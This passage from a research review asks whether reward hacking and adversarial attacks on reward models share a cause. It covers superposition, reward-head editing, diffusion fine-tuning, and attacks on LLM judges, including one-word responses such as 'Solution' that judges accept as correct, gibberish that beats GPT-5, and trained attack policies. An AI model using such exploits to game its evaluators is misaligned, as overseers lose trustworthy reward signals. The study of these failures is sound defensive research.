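Stevinson and colleagues then inserted a narrow layer just before the output of larger image classifiers. When this layer represented ten classes in two dimensions, the overlaps between classes predicted how an attack on one class would disturb the scores of unrelated ones, with a correlation of 0.89. For example, an attack that changed a classification from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship". With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16. Strengthening weight decay, a routine technique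 that keeps weights small, had a similar effect without any narrow layer, raising the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

Attacks still succeeded when the classes had enough room, so crowding in the last layer can't be the only cause of vulnerability. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't necessary.

In a reward model, interference would give an answer credit for something it lacks. For example, if two habits of style together activated the feature for factual accuracy, an answer with both habits would look accurate. But interference does the most damage when features combine in ways that are rare in ordinary text, and a policy under a KL penalty mostly writes ordinary text. Superposition therefore explains the nonsense strings that Kwa and colleagues searched for better than it explains padding. Even a reward model with unlimited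 room for features would give credit for length if length helped predict raters' choices.

### Clean neurons

In autumn 2026, several studies of neurons, the individual units in a network's intermediate layers, challenged the idea that networks crowd unrelated features together. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. About 7% have two related jobs.

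Cammarata also returned to InceptionV1, an image classifier that had supplied some of the best-known evidence for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had made sense to researchers, but 99% to 100% did after ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data. Smaller versions learned coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than packing unrelated things together. This contradicts the superposition account, in which unrelated features share space when space runs out.

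In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what each neuron adds to a language model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Some neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things have a single effect on the output. For example, one neuron is active in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in another about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. In both cases, it makes the word "John" more likely.

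Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that most neurons have a single role or one that far outweighs the others, though some have several. Their co-authors include Lewis, who wrote the superposition paper with Gorton.

Interference can still occur when neurons are clean, because their outputs can overlap. In a language model, each neuron adds its output to the *residual stream*, a list of numbers that passes from layer to layer. Three neurons with one job each could write A, B and C into the two-dimensional space above, and B and C together would still look like A. The image classifiers that Stevinson and colleagues used have 1,536 neurons in each layer of neurons but a stream of only 384 dimensions, so even clean neurons' outputs have to overlap.

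Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much noise. The residual stream matters most for reward models because the final score is usually read from it.

The estimates also describe how neurons behave on ordinary inputs, whereas an attacker looks for unusual ones. A rate of 1% in sampled cases is therefore little reassurance, because the attacker only needs to find the exceptions.

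The neuron studies weaken one argument for superposition. Gorton and Lewis suggest that adversarial training makes networks easier to interpret because it reduces superposition. But if ordinary networks already have interpretable neurons and are still easy to fool, such neurons are not a sign of robustness. Attacking the old and improved versions of InceptionV1 would help test this. If both were equally easy to fool, whatever made the old neurons hard to interpret could not be what made the network vulnerable.

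Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, questions whether features are directions at all. Hewitt found a single direction that made a language model perform four different tasks when added to its activity at four different strengths. If features were directions, increasing the strength should only produce more of the same feature. In another experiment, adding together two directions that each produced one task made the model perform an unrelated task. Superposition could explain this second result, since the direction for one feature can be the sum of the directions for two others, but it can't easily explain the first.

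### The features behind a high reward

In many reward models, the last step is linear. The model turns an answer into a list of numbers $h$, and the score is the dot product $w \cdot h$, where $w$ is a fixed list of weights called the *reward head*. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) reduced reward models' errors by editing only these weights.

They first built a test of 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and a "hacked" one containing a deliberate flaw. The hacked answers cite fake authorities, omit reasoning steps, drop necessary caveats or answer a slightly different question. For the legal and policy questions, a language model rewrote each good answer to add the flaw while keeping its length, so length bias can't explain the results there. Eight open reward models preferred the good answer in 68% to 84% of pairs, but one of them preferred it in only 21% of the pairs where the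 hacked answer dropped caveats.

The edit has four steps:

1. For each kind of flaw to be corrected, find training pairs where the reward model prefers the hacked answer.
2. Average the differences $h_{\text{hacked}} - h_{\text{good}}$ over those pairs to get one direction for each kind of flaw.
3. Combine the directions for the three or four worst kinds into a small subspace, and find the part of $w$ that lies in it, written $Pw$.
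4. Replace $w$ with $w - \alpha P w$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit.

With $\alpha = 1$, the subspace has no effect on the reward head's score. Liu and colleagues chose values between 1.10 and 2.50 for their eight models, which reverses the subspace's original effect. At $\alpha = 1.25$, for example, a feature in the subspace that used to add 1 point to the score subtracts 0.25 points.

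On new pairs with the targeted flaws, the models preferred the good answer about 86% of the time on average, up from about 62%. Retraining the models with examples of the flaws reached about 70%. On the other flaws, five models improved and three became slightly worse.

A reward model prefers the hacked answer exactly when $w \cdot (h_{\text{hacked}} - h_{\text{good}})$ is positive, so the average difference over such pairs has to overlap with $w$. Finding a "hacking" direction is therefore not very informative by itself. However, directions from about 20 training pairs per flaw, or fewer, also corrected mistakes on new pairs, which was not guaranteed. This suggests that the errors are systematic, as a learned preference would be, rather than unrelated accidents.

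Liu and colleagues also argue that the errors involve several interacting directions. They split each hacking direction into a part related to general style and a remainder. Removing the style part alone lowered the rate by 0.8 points on average and removing the remainder alone raised it by 5.3, but removing the whole direction raised it by 16.7. This is weak evidence of interaction, because the score is linear and the effects of the two parts therefore add up along any one hacking direction. The test records only which answer wins, and removing just one part may leave the wrong answer slightly ahead in most pairs.

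Some results hint that the flaws share directions with useful abilities. After the edit, one model's accuracy on a separate set of chat comparisons rose from 32% to 64%, but its accuracy on maths fell from 36% to 29%. Maths may have suffered because it shared directions with the flaws, or because the edit reversed the weights instead of removing them. The results show better resistance to flaws chosen in advance, but Liu and colleagues did not train a policy against an edited model, and a policy might find other flaws.

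In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained policies with RLHF and inferred the reward from what the training had changed. In the formula for the best policy, an answer's reward determines how much more probable training makes that answer. They therefore trained a new network to pick out the RLHF policy's answer when it was mixed with four from the starting policy, and used the network's score as an estimate of the reward. These estimates ranked answers much as the original reward models did, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.89.

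They then used a sparse autoencoder to split the reconstructed score into a sum of contributions from separate features. They called a feature a hacking feature if it raised the score on known hacked answers by much more than it usually did. For length bias, they found 22 such features: eight for wordy elaboration, six for restating the same point, five for unnecessary caveats and three for padding with lists. For a policy that refused too many harmless requests, they found 19, including some for stock refusals and hedging phrases.

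Penalising these features in further training cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while the policy refused slightly more of the harmful ones. In a separate test with a known gold reward, the gap between the proxy and the gold reward shrank from 1.86 to 0.41, and the gold reward rose.

The features come from the reconstruction, so they may not match the ones inside the original reward model. A sparse autoencoder always describes activity as a sum of separate features, so finding them is not evidence for superposition. The method also needs examples of hacked answers, so it can only find hacks that people already recognise. Within those limits, the features look like writing habits that a reader would notice, unlike the static added to the panda image, and a shared mechanism would have to produce both.

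### A direct test

None of these experiments varied superposition or non-robust features in a reward model and then measured reward hacking. An experimenter could adapt Stevinson and colleagues' method to do this. They could train several reward models on the same human comparisons, give each a narrow layer of a different width before the reward head, and keep the ones that are equally accurate on ordinary answers. They could then attack each model with a gradient search, train a policy against each, and track the gold reward. If wider layers made the models harder to attack and also delayed overoptimisation, that would be good evidence of a shared cause. If the models became harder to attack but the policies still padded their answers, superposition would explain only the adversarial examples.

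An experimenter could vary the training data in the same way, choosing comparisons in which length doesn't predict which answer raters prefer. Policies trained on the resulting reward model should stop padding their answers. If gradient attacks on the reward model still worked as well as before, padding and vulnerability to attack would depend on different properties of the network.

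## Do image generators trained on a reward's gradient produce adversarial images?

Unlike RLHF on language models, some methods for training image generators use the gradient of the reward with respect to the output. Each update starts with the same calculation as the panda attack, with a reward in place of the classifier's loss. If reward hacking is ever a form of adversarial attack, it is most likely to be one in these methods.

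### Training through the picture

Most of these generators are *diffusion models*, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step, guided by a text prompt, until a picture remains. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, trained them to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{c,z}\big[\,r(x(\theta, c, z),\, c)\,\big]$$

where $c$ is the prompt, $z$ the starting noise, $\theta$ the generator's weights and $x$ the finished picture. Their method, DRaFT, repeats five steps:

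1. Choose a prompt and some random noise, and generate a picture in 50 denoising steps.
2. Score the picture with the reward model.
3. Calculate the gradient of the score with respect to the picture.
4. Work backwards through the denoising steps to find how each weight affected the picture, and therefore the score.
5. Change the weights in the direction that raises the score.

*Direct reward backpropagation* trains an image generator by passing the reward's gradient back through its denoising steps. Clark and colleagues' version, DRaFT, raised scores from an aesthetic predictor more than 200 times faster than an earlier reinforcement learning method. They found that it learned faster when the gradient passed back through only the last few denoising steps, because gradients exploded over longer stretches.

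Step 4 is where training departs from an attack. Let $g$ be the gradient from step 3, and let $A$ be the table of derivatives that records how each pixel value responds to each weight. The gradient for the weights is $A^\top g$, so a small update of size $\eta$ changes the picture by about

$$\Delta x \approx \eta\, A A^\top g$$

An attacker with a limit on the Euclidean length of the change would move the picture along $g$. Training favours changes the generator can make easily. Suppose one weight controls colour saturation and another controls a pattern of static, and the same adjustment to each weight changes saturation 100 times as much as static. Suppose also that the reward model is ten times as sensitive to static as to saturation. The attacker changes the static ten times as much as the saturation, while training changes the saturation 1,000 times as much as the static. Training on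 the gradient can therefore produce visible flaws even if the reward model's worst weakness is to invisible changes.

### Confident labels for meaningless pictures

Following the gradient directly in pixels, without a generator, produces much stranger pictures. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) started from the average of a classifier's training photographs plus a little noise, then followed the gradient of one category's score until the classifier gave that category 99.99% confidence. Most of the resulting images were unrecognisable to people.

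They also searched without the gradient, by making random changes and keeping those that raised the score. When the search changed pixels independently, the median confidence was only about 22% after 20,000 rounds. When a small network drew each picture from the pixels' coordinates, which favours regular patterns, the median reached 88% after 5,000 rounds. Those pictures often contained a real feature of the named object, such as red stitching on white for "baseball". The errors a search finds therefore depend partly on how it produces its pictures, with or without a gradient.

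### One method, two kinds of reward

Clark and colleagues also used DRaFT to make adversarial examples on purpose. They gave the generator prompts such as "mouse" and rewarded it when an image classifier labelled the result "cat". The generator learned to add cat-like textures to animals that mostly kept their own shapes. These images are adversarial examples in the broad sense, because the generator was trained to make the classifier wrong. But the textures are clearly visible, and they exploit the classifier's general reliance on texture over shape.

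When the reward was the aesthetic predictor, the pictures improved at first and then became near copies of one another. Clark and colleagues call this reward hacking and attribute it to deficiencies in the reward. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) argues that this loss of variety follows from maximising average reward, whatever the reward is. Korbak and colleagues made the same point about RLHF without a KL penalty. A loss of variety is therefore not evidence that the reward model was fooled, as bad pictures with high scores would be.

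A related method produces such pictures and resembles an attack even more closely, because it leaves the generator's weights unchanged and follows the reward's gradient to adjust the starting noise for a single picture. *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports that an existing version of this method, given the prompt "generate an image of a fly", produced a picture that earned a high aesthetic score but contained no fly. With a reward for darkness, the pictures became almost completely black, and a white cat that the prompt had asked for disappeared.

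That version already limited how far the noise could move. Zhai and colleagues found that this was not enough, because tiny changes to the noise can produce very different pictures. A limit on the noise therefore guarantees nothing about what the picture shows, unlike the panda attack's limit on pixel changes. Zhai and colleagues instead penalised pictures for differing from what the generator would normally produce, and people preferred their results in about 80% of comparisons.

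### Measuring a reward's sharpness

The most direct argument that the two phenomena are the same comes from Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*. They describe reward hacking in this kind of training as a form of adversarial attack. On their account, the generator exploits directions in which a small change to the picture raises the score a lot without making the picture better. They measure a reward's *sharpness* as

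$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\,r(x) - \min_{|\varepsilon| \le \rho} r(x + \varepsilon)\Big]$$

which is the average amount that the worst small change to a picture can lower its score. They estimate it by taking one step of length $\rho$ directly against the gradient.

Kim and Sim used DRaFT to train the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, with HPSv2, a model that predicts which pictures people prefer, as the reward. During training, they tracked the reward's sharpness and the scores from two other preference models, which stood in for real human preference. Higher sharpness correlated with lower scores from both models (−0.802 for PickScore and −0.669 for ImageReward).

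Both stand-ins, PickScore and ImageReward, are reward models with their own flaws. PickScore is also not fully independent of HPSv2, the reward used in training. According to *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026), PickScore and HPSv2 both adapt the same older model, CLIP, so they may share some errors. ImageReward has a different base model, and its scores correlated less strongly with sharpness than PickScore's did.

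The correlations also come from measurements at successive points in training. If sharpness tends to rise during training while picture quality tends to fall, the two will correlate even if neither affects the other. The number of training steps would also correlate with falling quality. Comparing several reward models at the same stage of training would be more informative.

For small $\rho$, the sharpness $S$ is approximately $\rho$ times the average length of the gradient, so it mostly measures how steep the reward is. A linear reward $w \cdot x$ has a sharpness of $\rho|w|$ everywhere, although it has no peaks. High sharpness can therefore mean that an image sits on an isolated spike in the reward, as an adversarial example might, or that the reward rises steeply and steadily with a property such as colour brightness.

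### Training against the worst nearby picture

An intervention is better evidence than a correlation, and Kim and Sim's defence is one. It changes each round of training as follows:

1. Generate a picture and find the small change to it that lowers its score most.
2. Find the small change to the generator's weights that lowers the score most.
3. Generate the picture again with the changed weights, add the change from step 1, and score the result.
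4. Use the gradient of that score to update the original weights.

The generator now gains little from a picture on a narrow spike in the reward, because very similar pictures score badly. Steps 1 and 2 borrow from adversarial training and from *sharpness-aware minimisation*, which trains a network to do well even after the worst small change to its weights.

The table shows results from one set of experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using a fast variant of DRaFT. HPSv2.1 is the version of the training reward that Kim and Sim used for evaluation.

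| Training | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| DRaFT variant | 26.87 | 20.67 | 0.126 |
| With changes to pictures | 27.30 | 20.82 | 0.182 |
| With changes to weights | 27.83 | 20.78 | 0.157 |
| With both | 28.28 | 20.91 | 0.191 |

The defence raised every score, but ordinary training had already raised PickScore and ImageReward above their starting values, so there was little reward hacking for the defence to prevent. The benefit is clearer with AlignProp, another gradient-based method, which lowered PickScore from 20.55 to 20.21 without the defence and raised it to 21.53 when the defence was used.

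The rise in HPSv2.1 is harder to reconcile with the theory. If ordinary training had reached its score by exploiting sharp errors, blocking those errors should have lowered the score. Instead the score rose, from about 25 to 32 with AlignProp. The defence may be helping partly because it makes training more effective in general.

Kim and Sim found similar gains with larger generators. But with a method called DRTune, using either part of the defence alone slightly lowered PickScore. When 17 people compared pictures, the results favoured the defence, though Kim and Sim acknowledge that the study was too small to be conclusive.

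Kim and Sim considered a robust reward model impractical to build, so their defence changes the generator's search and leaves the reward model unchanged. A direct attack would fool the reward model as easily as before, so the defence would not be a shared remedy for reward hacking and adversarial examples.

The defence, like Ackermann and colleagues' theory, doesn't cover a steady bias. For a linear reward, the lowest-scoring nearby picture always scores $\rho|w|$ less than the picture itself, so the defence changes neither the gradient nor the training.

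### Does access to the gradient matter?

Hong and colleagues report an earlier hypothesis that gradient-based methods are more prone to reward hacking because they have direct access to the reward's gradient. Mathematically, this access seems to affect mainly speed. Reinforcement learning and direct backpropagation both estimate the slope of the average reward with respect to the generator's weights. The two estimates agree on average if the reward is smooth, the generator samples at random, and backpropagation runs through every step. The reinforcement learning estimate is much noisier.

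Noise in the estimated gradient matters most for errors that need many precise changes. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 150,000 pixel values, and a method without access to the gradient estimates it by scoring 1,000 randomly altered images. The estimate has a cosine similarity of about 0.08 with the true gradient. If the method adjusts ten broad properties instead, such as brightness and saturation, 1,000 scores give a similarity of about 0.99. Such a method should therefore find broad errors easily but fine pixel patterns slowly.

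Hong and colleagues' experiments fit this prediction. They used reinforcement learning to train Janus-Pro, a generator that builds a picture from a sequence of tokens. They tried four rewards: an object detector, a model that judges whether the picture matches the prompt, HPS, and a combination of HPS and the detector. Training on each reward improved the qualities it measured but made others worse, and the generator learned to exploit all four. With HPS as the reward, the generator's scores on various measures began to collapse soon after 1,200 training steps.

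*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a diffusion model also trained without the reward's gradient. One reward checked whether software could read the requested text in the picture. The other, GenEval, checked whether the right objects appeared in the right numbers, colours and positions. The quality scores below come from HPSv3, a preference model not used in training.

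| Training | Text reward | Quality | GenEval reward | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No KL penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| KL penalty | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

At the same number of training steps, the KL penalty protected quality but also kept the proxy reward lower. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, compared runs at similar rewards and saw similar hacking with and without the penalty. They concluded that the penalty mainly changes when hacking appears. They judged this by eye and gave no measurements, but it resembles Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty acted like early stopping.

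A high proxy score doesn't require hacking, however. GARDO, He and colleagues' method, matched the unpenalised runs on both rewards with much less loss of quality. It applies the KL penalty only to the roughly 10% of pictures whose rank under the proxy most exceeds their rank under two other reward models. It also updates the reference model periodically and gives extra credit to good pictures that differ from the rest.

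The right way to test whether gradient access matters is to compare methods at equal scores, because a faster method will have raised its score more after the same number of steps. *Explore or Converge?* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared reinforcement learning methods this way, training each until its aesthetic score was close to 6. On one measure of variety, the original generator scored 0.646, and six existing methods ranged from 0.517 to 0.647. How a method searches can therefore affect variety even at the same proxy score. The missing experiment would train one generator on one reward with and without the gradient, stop both runs at the same score, and ask people to judge the pictures.

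### What the hacked pictures look like

The known hacks look much the same whether or not the method used the reward's gradient. Zhai and colleagues describe oversaturated, unnatural pictures from gradient-based noise search, and Hong and colleagues saw oversaturated colours when they trained on HPS without its gradient. Liang and colleagues saw recurring styles and colours with preference rewards. With rule-based rewards such as GenEval, the hacking was typically more severe, and backgrounds became simpler or vanished. Unpenalised runs by He and colleagues produced noise, blurred backgrounds and ripples beside sharp edges.

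A person can see all of these flaws, whereas the static added to the panda is invisible. Most of the hacked pictures also still show recognisable objects, unlike Nguyen and colleagues' images. But a hacked picture could also contain patterns that raise its score and are too faint to see. Kim and Sim's sharpness results are consistent with this, though a reward that depends strongly on visible features could produce them too.

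Some of the flaws may not raise the score. Hong and colleagues found distorted objects, duplicated limbs and separate things merged, such as a human body with a bear's head, under every reward they tried. They then tested reward models on 202 pairs of pictures, each with one clean picture and one containing such a flaw. HPS scored the clean picture higher in 108 pairs and the flawed one higher in 94, which is close to chance. The object detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs.

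An attacker selects a change because it moves the score. If a reward ignores extra limbs, training on it neither encourages nor discourages them, so they can appear as a side effect of other changes. The aesthetic predictor may be an exception, since it scored the flawed picture higher in 118 of the 202 pairs.

To fix this, Hong and colleagues added the missing check for unrealistic flaws to the reward. They used about 200 example pictures to refine a prompt that asks a vision-language model whether a picture contains such flaws. With this prompt, the model rated the clean picture higher in 161 of the 202 pairs. When they trained the generator on HPS and this check together, its realism score on a separate benchmark was 0.58, compared with 0.45 for HPS alone, but its aesthetic score was 0.55 instead of 0.61.

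## Do attacks on language reward models and reward hacking exploit the same flaws?

Researchers have attacked language reward models and have also trained policies to maximize the scores these models give. If both methods exploit the same flaws, they should find similar answers, and fixing the flaws that one finds should hinder the other.

### A reward hack that works as an attack

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the clearest overlap by accident while training a policy to answer reasoning questions, as they report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. The reward came from a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which received the question, a reference answer and the policy's answer, and judged whether the two answers matched. In one run, the policy stopped solving problems and its answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. They contained only opening phrases such as "Thought process:"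 or "Let's solve this problem step by step.", which the judge kept marking as correct.

Zhao and colleagues then tried these phrases as attacks on other judges. They answered questions from five collections with ten fixed responses, including a colon, a blank space and the word "Solution" in four languages. On average, Qwen2.5-72B accepted them 66.8% of the time, Llama 3 70B 80.6%, GPT-4o 14.6% and Claude 4 12.4%.

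A policy could learn these exploits during training because they are short. If the starting policy writes only "Solution" once in a million answers, always doing so adds a KL penalty of just 0.69 points at $\beta = 0.05$. A "yes" from the judge earns a full point, so a policy that gets most questions wrong would score higher by doing this.

The flaw may not involve the kind of fragile patterns that mislead image classifiers. When Zhao and colleagues left the question out of the judge's prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's false acceptance rate on school maths fell from 87.6% to zero. Perhaps a judge given the question solves it, matches its own solution to the reference, and accepts the policy's answer with little regard to what it says. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same change only lowered the rate from 62.3% to 50.1% on a collection of general reasoning questions.

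Retraining nearly eliminated the problem. Zhao and colleagues took the first sentence of each of 20,000 model-written solutions, labelled these sentences incorrect and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on the combined set accepted the ten responses 0.1% of the time, compared with 12.6% for the starting model. Training the same starting model on the ordinary examples alone reduced the rate to 1.1%, so most of the improvement came from ordinary judge training.

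### Nonsense that outscores GPT-5

A policy that writes "Solution" and stops is still writing English. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, removed that restriction while keeping the usual training method. Language models handle tokens as numbers, and each family of models has its own numbering. The experiment puts a fixed translation between the policy and the reward model:

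1. The policy answers a prompt, producing a list of token numbers.
2. The translation turns each number into a different token. In one version, a Qwen model writes the numbers and a Llama model's vocabulary decodes them. In the other, both models share a vocabulary, but a random shuffle reassigns its tokens.
3. The reward model scores the resulting text, which is nonsense.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the policy's high-scoring answers more probable, with no KL penalty.

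The policy never sees the reward model's weights or gradient. Zhang and colleagues trained the policy on 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations and tested it on 100 others, with eight answers per prompt. The target reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models.

| Answers | Average score | Share beating GPT-5's answer |
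|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +17.48 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Different vocabularies | +33.64 | 97.6% |
| Shuffled vocabulary | +43.78 | 100% |

When asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the policy with the shuffled vocabulary produced programming terms such as "BrowserAnimationModule" mixed with fragments of several languages. The reward model scored this output at +43.75 and GPT-5's story at +30.63. A second reward model, built on Qwen, also scored the nonsense higher in more than 90% of cases.

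Random tokens score low, so the reward model doesn't simply give high scores to unfamiliar text. High-scoring nonsense is rare, and the search has to find it, but it was common enough for reinforcement learning to sample and reinforce. Before any training, the shuffled answers averaged −18.15, yet about 1.1% of them already scored higher than GPT-5's.

The translation in effect gives the policy a new starting distribution, in which nonsense is the ordinary output. The same kind of optimiser produces padded and flattering answers when it starts from fluent text. Whether a search's result looks like a reward hack or an adversarial example therefore depends partly on the space the search covers, as it did for the image searches that drew either independent pixels or regular patterns. Some of the effect could come from dropping the KL penalty, so a control run with the same reward model, no penalty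 and untranslated text would strengthen the evidence.

A KL penalty would normally keep a chatbot from producing this nonsense, as it would the 100-token string in the earlier example. If each of the 2,048 tokens were as improbable as the tokens in that example, the 26-point lead over GPT-5's answers would outweigh the penalty only if $\beta$ were below about 0.001. The true limit is somewhat higher because the strings are repetitive, and a language model assigns higher probability to tokens that continue a repetition.

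The nonsense also gains much of its reward in one jump, unlike padding, which gains reward gradually. When Zhang and colleagues truncated the answers from the first version, those with up to 1,792 tokens scored lower on average than GPT-5's answers. The average rose from about +7 at 1,792 tokens to over +30 at 2,048, so the exploit depends on most of the sequence being present.

### A policy that is trained to attack

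Attackers can also stay within ordinary language. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a policy to write answers that one reward model scores well and another scores badly. Its reward was

$$R_1(x) - \lambda R_2(x)$$

where $R_1$ is the score from the target and $R_2$ the score from a second reward model. The policy earned this only if $R_1(x)$ was higher than the average for the starting policy's answers to the same prompt. The weight $\lambda$ was between 8 and 12, so the policy gained most by making the second score very low.

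In the main comparison, the target and the second reward model differed only in the order of their training data, and a larger reward model supplied the gold reward. An attack succeeded if the target scored an answer higher than an alternative but the gold model scored it lower. The attack passed a stricter test if the target scored the answer above average but the gold model scored it at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. The table gives the results for 128 training prompts.

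| How the answers were found | Success | Strict success |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained to attack | 99.3% | 92.9% |
| Ordinary RLHF, continued for three times the best number of steps | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| Swapping words for synonyms | 9.6% | 0% |
| Rewriting in another style | 0% | 0% |
| Using answers to other prompts | 0% | 0% |

Bukharin and colleagues found that the overoptimised policy's answers were often good, apart from quirks such as too much formatting, and not necessarily worse than the starting policy's. Human annotators saw a similar gap in tests on three leading reward models. The attack policy succeeded in 79% to 100% of the sampled cases, compared with 18% to 24% for ordinary overoptimisation.

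Both policies learned by reinforcement, so the gap comes largely from what each was rewarded for. The attack policy gains a great deal by making its answers bad, which an ordinary policy has no incentive to do. In this respect, the attack policy resembles the attacker in the linear example who also tries to lower the true objective. A further experiment supports this reading. When Bukharin and colleagues gave the two reward models equal weight, so that the policy was rewarded for disagreement between them rather than for especially low scores from the second, strict success fell from 92.9% to 16.4%.

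The test counts only cases where the answer ends up worse, so it misses cases where a policy exploits a flaw but also improves its answer. The low figure for ordinary RLHF therefore doesn't show that the target has few exploitable flaws, or that policies exploit different flaws than attacks do.

The attacks found high-scoring answers that don't resemble the padding and flattery that ordinary training produces. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt. Llama-Nemotron 70B rewarded long answers with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B rewarded answers without punctuation. A reader would notice any of these flaws. The reward models also had different weaknesses, since attacks on the Skywork model transferred weakly to the others, and attacks on one Nemotron model didn't transfer to the other at all.

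The method partly explains this. It searches for answers that a second reward model scores low, so it misses flaws that both models share. In the attack on Nemotron 340B, for example, the second model was Llama-Nemotron 70B, and an answer that both wrongly scored high would have counted as a failed attack.

### Errors that reward models share

Combining several reward models in an *ensemble* helps to separate shared errors from individual ones. If five reward models have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the error of their average has a standard deviation of about 0.45. But if all five overrate compliments by 2 points, their average does too.

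*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a version of this for trained policies. When the members' errors average out to zero, the gold reward approaches the best achievable value, and the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of members. If the members share a bias, adding more only brings the policy closer to the optimum for the biased reward.

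Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) had already seen both effects in *Helping or Herding?*. For each task and model size, they trained 25 small reward models, with five training runs from each of five underlying language models that differed only in their random seed. The 25 were almost equally accurate on familiar text, but they disagreed much more on answers from a trained policy, especially if they came from different underlying models.

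Averaging five reward models with different underlying models helped. When the ensemble picked the best of several summaries, an automatic evaluator preferred its choice to the starting policy's summary 90% of the time, against 85.3% for a typical single reward model. But some hacks survived:

- With a reward for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, although only about 8% of the answers in the human comparisons were lists.
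- With a reward for summary quality, summaries became twice as long and copied longer passages from the original.
- With a reward for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

The reward models in the ensemble tended to push the policy in the same direction. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that a policy can move so far from the training data that every model extrapolates in the same wrong way. The bias toward length and copying was already in the data, because raters slightly preferred longer summaries and ones that copied more.

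Using language models as judges doesn't prevent reward hacking. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy learned school maths from the judgments of several language models at once. The reward was smoother than with one judge, but late in training it still rose while accuracy fell. The policy seemed to have found strategies that worked on all the judges.

Ensembles thus offer some evidence against a shared cause. Hacks that survive averaging exploit errors that many reward models share, probably because their training data is similar. The attacks that Bukharin and colleagues found depend more on the particular network. They also measured the correlation between two reward models' disagreement and the gold reward, which was −0.70 for the attack policy's answers but only −0.05 for the starting policy's. Disagreement is therefore a good sign of an attack but barely predicts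 the quality of ordinary answers.

This division has exceptions. The phrases Zhao and colleagues discovered fool judges from several companies, so an exploit can be both bizarre and common to many models. Attacks on images often transfer between networks too, and an ensemble doesn't protect against those that transfer.

### Training on the attacks

Bukharin and colleagues next used their attacks to improve the reward model. They built about 1,000 comparisons, each pairing a successful attack with one of the starting policy's better answers and marking that answer as preferred. They added these to the human comparisons, trained a new reward model from scratch, attacked the new model and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

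They then ran ordinary RLHF with the hardened reward model, which comes close to directly testing whether one remedy works against both attacks and reward hacking. In the experiment with real human preferences, the policy kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with a conventional reward model. In the experiment with a gold reward, the best result was only slightly better than before, but the later collapse almost disappeared, and the policy did little padding.

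A reward model can also become harder to hack by training on examples that don't work as attacks, which complicates the result. One of the comparison methods trains the reward model to prefer an answer written for the prompt to an answer written for some other prompt. The mismatched answers never succeeded as attacks, yet Bukharin and colleagues found the method to be "quite a strong baseline" for preventing reward hacking, although adversarial training was more stable.

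Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, asked whether a defence against one attack protects a model against others. They attacked reward models in four ways: with typing errors and misplaced words, token swaps guided by the gradient, plausible word swaps suggested by a language model, and an inserted unrelated sentence. They trained reward models with five defences, each at several strengths. Three used the attacks themselves, one shifted the numbers that represent each token inside the model, and one taught the model to score paraphrases alike.

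The table shows the correlation between the strength of each defence and resistance to each attack. Positive numbers mean that a stronger defence made the reward model harder to fool.

| Attack | Trained on simple errors | Trained on gradient-guided swaps | Trained on shifted token numbers | Trained on inserted sentences | Trained on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple errors | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
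| Gradient-guided swaps | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| Plausible word swaps | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| Inserted sentences | 0.17 | 0.28 | −0.07 | 0.42 | 0.03 |

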